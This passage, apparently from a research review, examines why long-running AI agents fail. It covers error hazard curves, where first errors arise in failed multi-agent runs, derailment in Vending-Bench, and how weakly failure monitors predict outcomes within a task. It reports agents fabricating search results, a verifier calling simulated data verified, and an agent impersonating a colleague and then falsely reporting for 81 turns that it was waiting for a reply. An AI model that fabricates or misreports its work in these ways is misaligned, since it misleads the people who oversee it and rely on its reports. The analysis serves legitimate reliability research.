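|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 0.46% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 0.46% |

The hazard rises at first in both columns, so a Weibull curve fitted to the early steps would have a k above 1. But no run in the model deteriorates gradually. A run contaminated for 50 steps is no more likely to fail on the next step than one contaminated for a single step. The average hazard rises only because a growing share of the runs is contaminated, and it levels off when that share does.

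Frequent correction can in principle support very long runs. Wang and colleagues cite a system that completed a million-step task by dividing it into small pieces, checking for errors and deciding by vote. Without correction, an agent would need an error rate below about 7 in 10 million per step to have a 50% chance of finishing such a task.

### Where errors enter a failed run

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. They used Claude, a language model, to read each run in full and record the earliest error that led to the failure, how it spread, and what might have stopped it.

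In the 88 runs from the larger of the two datasets, the first error occurred a median of 18% of the way through. A typical first error therefore affected most of the run before anyone could see the failure. Of the 95 first errors, 40 were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 25 were fabrications, such as a search result the agent never obtained.

The first error in a run can come early even if the start is no riskier than the rest. If each of 60 steps has a 5% chance of error, the median first error, among runs that have one, comes at about step 13, or 0.2 of the run. The study includes only failed runs, so it cannot show how often an agent makes an early error and still succeeds.

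In 72% of the runs, something the agents saw or wrote before the failure contradicted the mistaken belief that caused it, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to a suspected problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan. None of these responses completely removed the error. Often the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief.

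Restoring the agent's own state to the point just before the error would have been enough to correct it in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In the remaining 4, the error had already spread to information that the agents shared.

The 35 runs are the closest to wear, since a clean state would have removed the problem. The 56 are more like design faults, which a restart cannot fix. Both figures are the annotator's judgements, because nobody restored the runs to check. A language model can also produce a different plan on a second attempt. Human annotators had marked a decisive mistake in the same 88 runs, and the origin Claude identified was within one step of it in 59% of them.

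Wang and colleagues also describe a case in which restoring the agent would have left damage behind. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to an earlier state would clear its false belief but not restore the account's name. Restarting can also add damage. In one test they cite, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation message carried out the same action twice in 53% of trials.

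Some failures came from outside the agents' reasoning. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's human annotators blamed a different agent for 21 of these 25 failures.

### Derailment in a simulated business

Some of the longest runs are in Vending-Bench, a vending-machine test where a single run can exceed 20 million tokens, although each decision is simple. Wang and colleagues report that runs went off course when agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into repeated loops.

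The breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the context was, so the amount of text does not seem to be the damage. *The Horizon Gap* interprets the results as a split between runs that go well and runs that derail, with no reliable way to predict the trigger. This fits the three-state model with very little recovery better than it fits a slowly growing crack, because accumulating damage should produce many runs between these two outcomes.

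### Predicting failure during a run

Several monitoring systems seem to predict agent failures well. Researchers usually evaluate them by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Reported AUROCs for recent monitors are between 0.85 and 0.94.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that AUROC scores for predictors of agent failure mostly reflect how hard the tasks are. In its example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it uses no information from the runs themselves and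 cannot tell which attempts at either task will fail.

When the researchers compared only runs of the same task by the same model, monitors that judged a run early scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Probes of the model's internal activations were also weak. Prediction was better later in a run and for less capable agents. The researchers estimate that stopping runs early would save effort only if a monitor scored roughly 0.84 to 0.93 within a task.

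Whether a run fails also depends in large part on the task. In one dataset, a model attempted each of 500 programming tasks ten times, and 203 had both successes and failures. On the other 297, all ten attempts had the same outcome, so if they failed, another restart would probably not have helped.

One warning sign within a run is that the agent mentions a conflict in its reasoning and continues anyway. *Strained Coherence* (2026) found that, among 44 runs of a Qwen agent, those with this sign failed 47 percentage points more often than the others. But the sign typically appeared 83% to 84% of the way through the run. In a second group of 43 runs, with a different model, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

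Mistakes are hard to locate even after a run has ended. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs, and none identified the exact step in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs. Scout, a much smaller model they trained on human labels, did better. Using Scout to choose among several finished attempts raised success on a set of computer tasks to 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by a leading agent. This method doesn't give early warning, because the agent has to complete every attempt first.

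### Errors in the context as a damage variable

The best candidate for a damage variable in an agent run is the share of wrong steps in the agent's context. In the running-sum task, it meets the first criterion because the experimenter can calculate it at any turn without waiting for the next error. In most real tasks, someone would first have to identify the wrong steps, which current models do poorly.

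The share of wrong steps can fall without outside repair, because each correct step lowers it. The total number of errors in the context falls only when somebody removes them, but it includes mistakes that the agent has already corrected. A software agent can repair its own damage by fixing its code after a failing test, which a cracked wing cannot do. Neither measure therefore satisfies the second criterion well.

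Equal values can also carry different risks. A history of only wrong answers had no effect on the reasoning versions of Qwen3, but a partly wrong one lowered the accuracy of ordinary models. How serious an error is also depends on the setting, as the difference between software and computer-use agents shows. The fourth criterion is not met for now, because early monitors can hardly distinguish runs of the same task that will fail from those that will succeed. No growth law carries over to new conditions, because the chance that one error leads to another varies with the model and the type of work.

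Contamination seems to be graded in some tasks and to work more like a switch in others. In the running sum it is graded, since accuracy kept falling as the share of wrong answers rose. In realistic runs, the evidence fits a switch somewhat better, though the agent can sometimes reset it. After a single wrong step, the risk of an error on the next step is more than ten times higher, and vending-machine businesses tend either to do well or to collapse. But Rahman and colleagues also found that about 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point, which a switch does not explain. A direct test would be to plant one, two or five errors in otherwise identical runs of a realistic task and measure whether each additional error raises the risk further.
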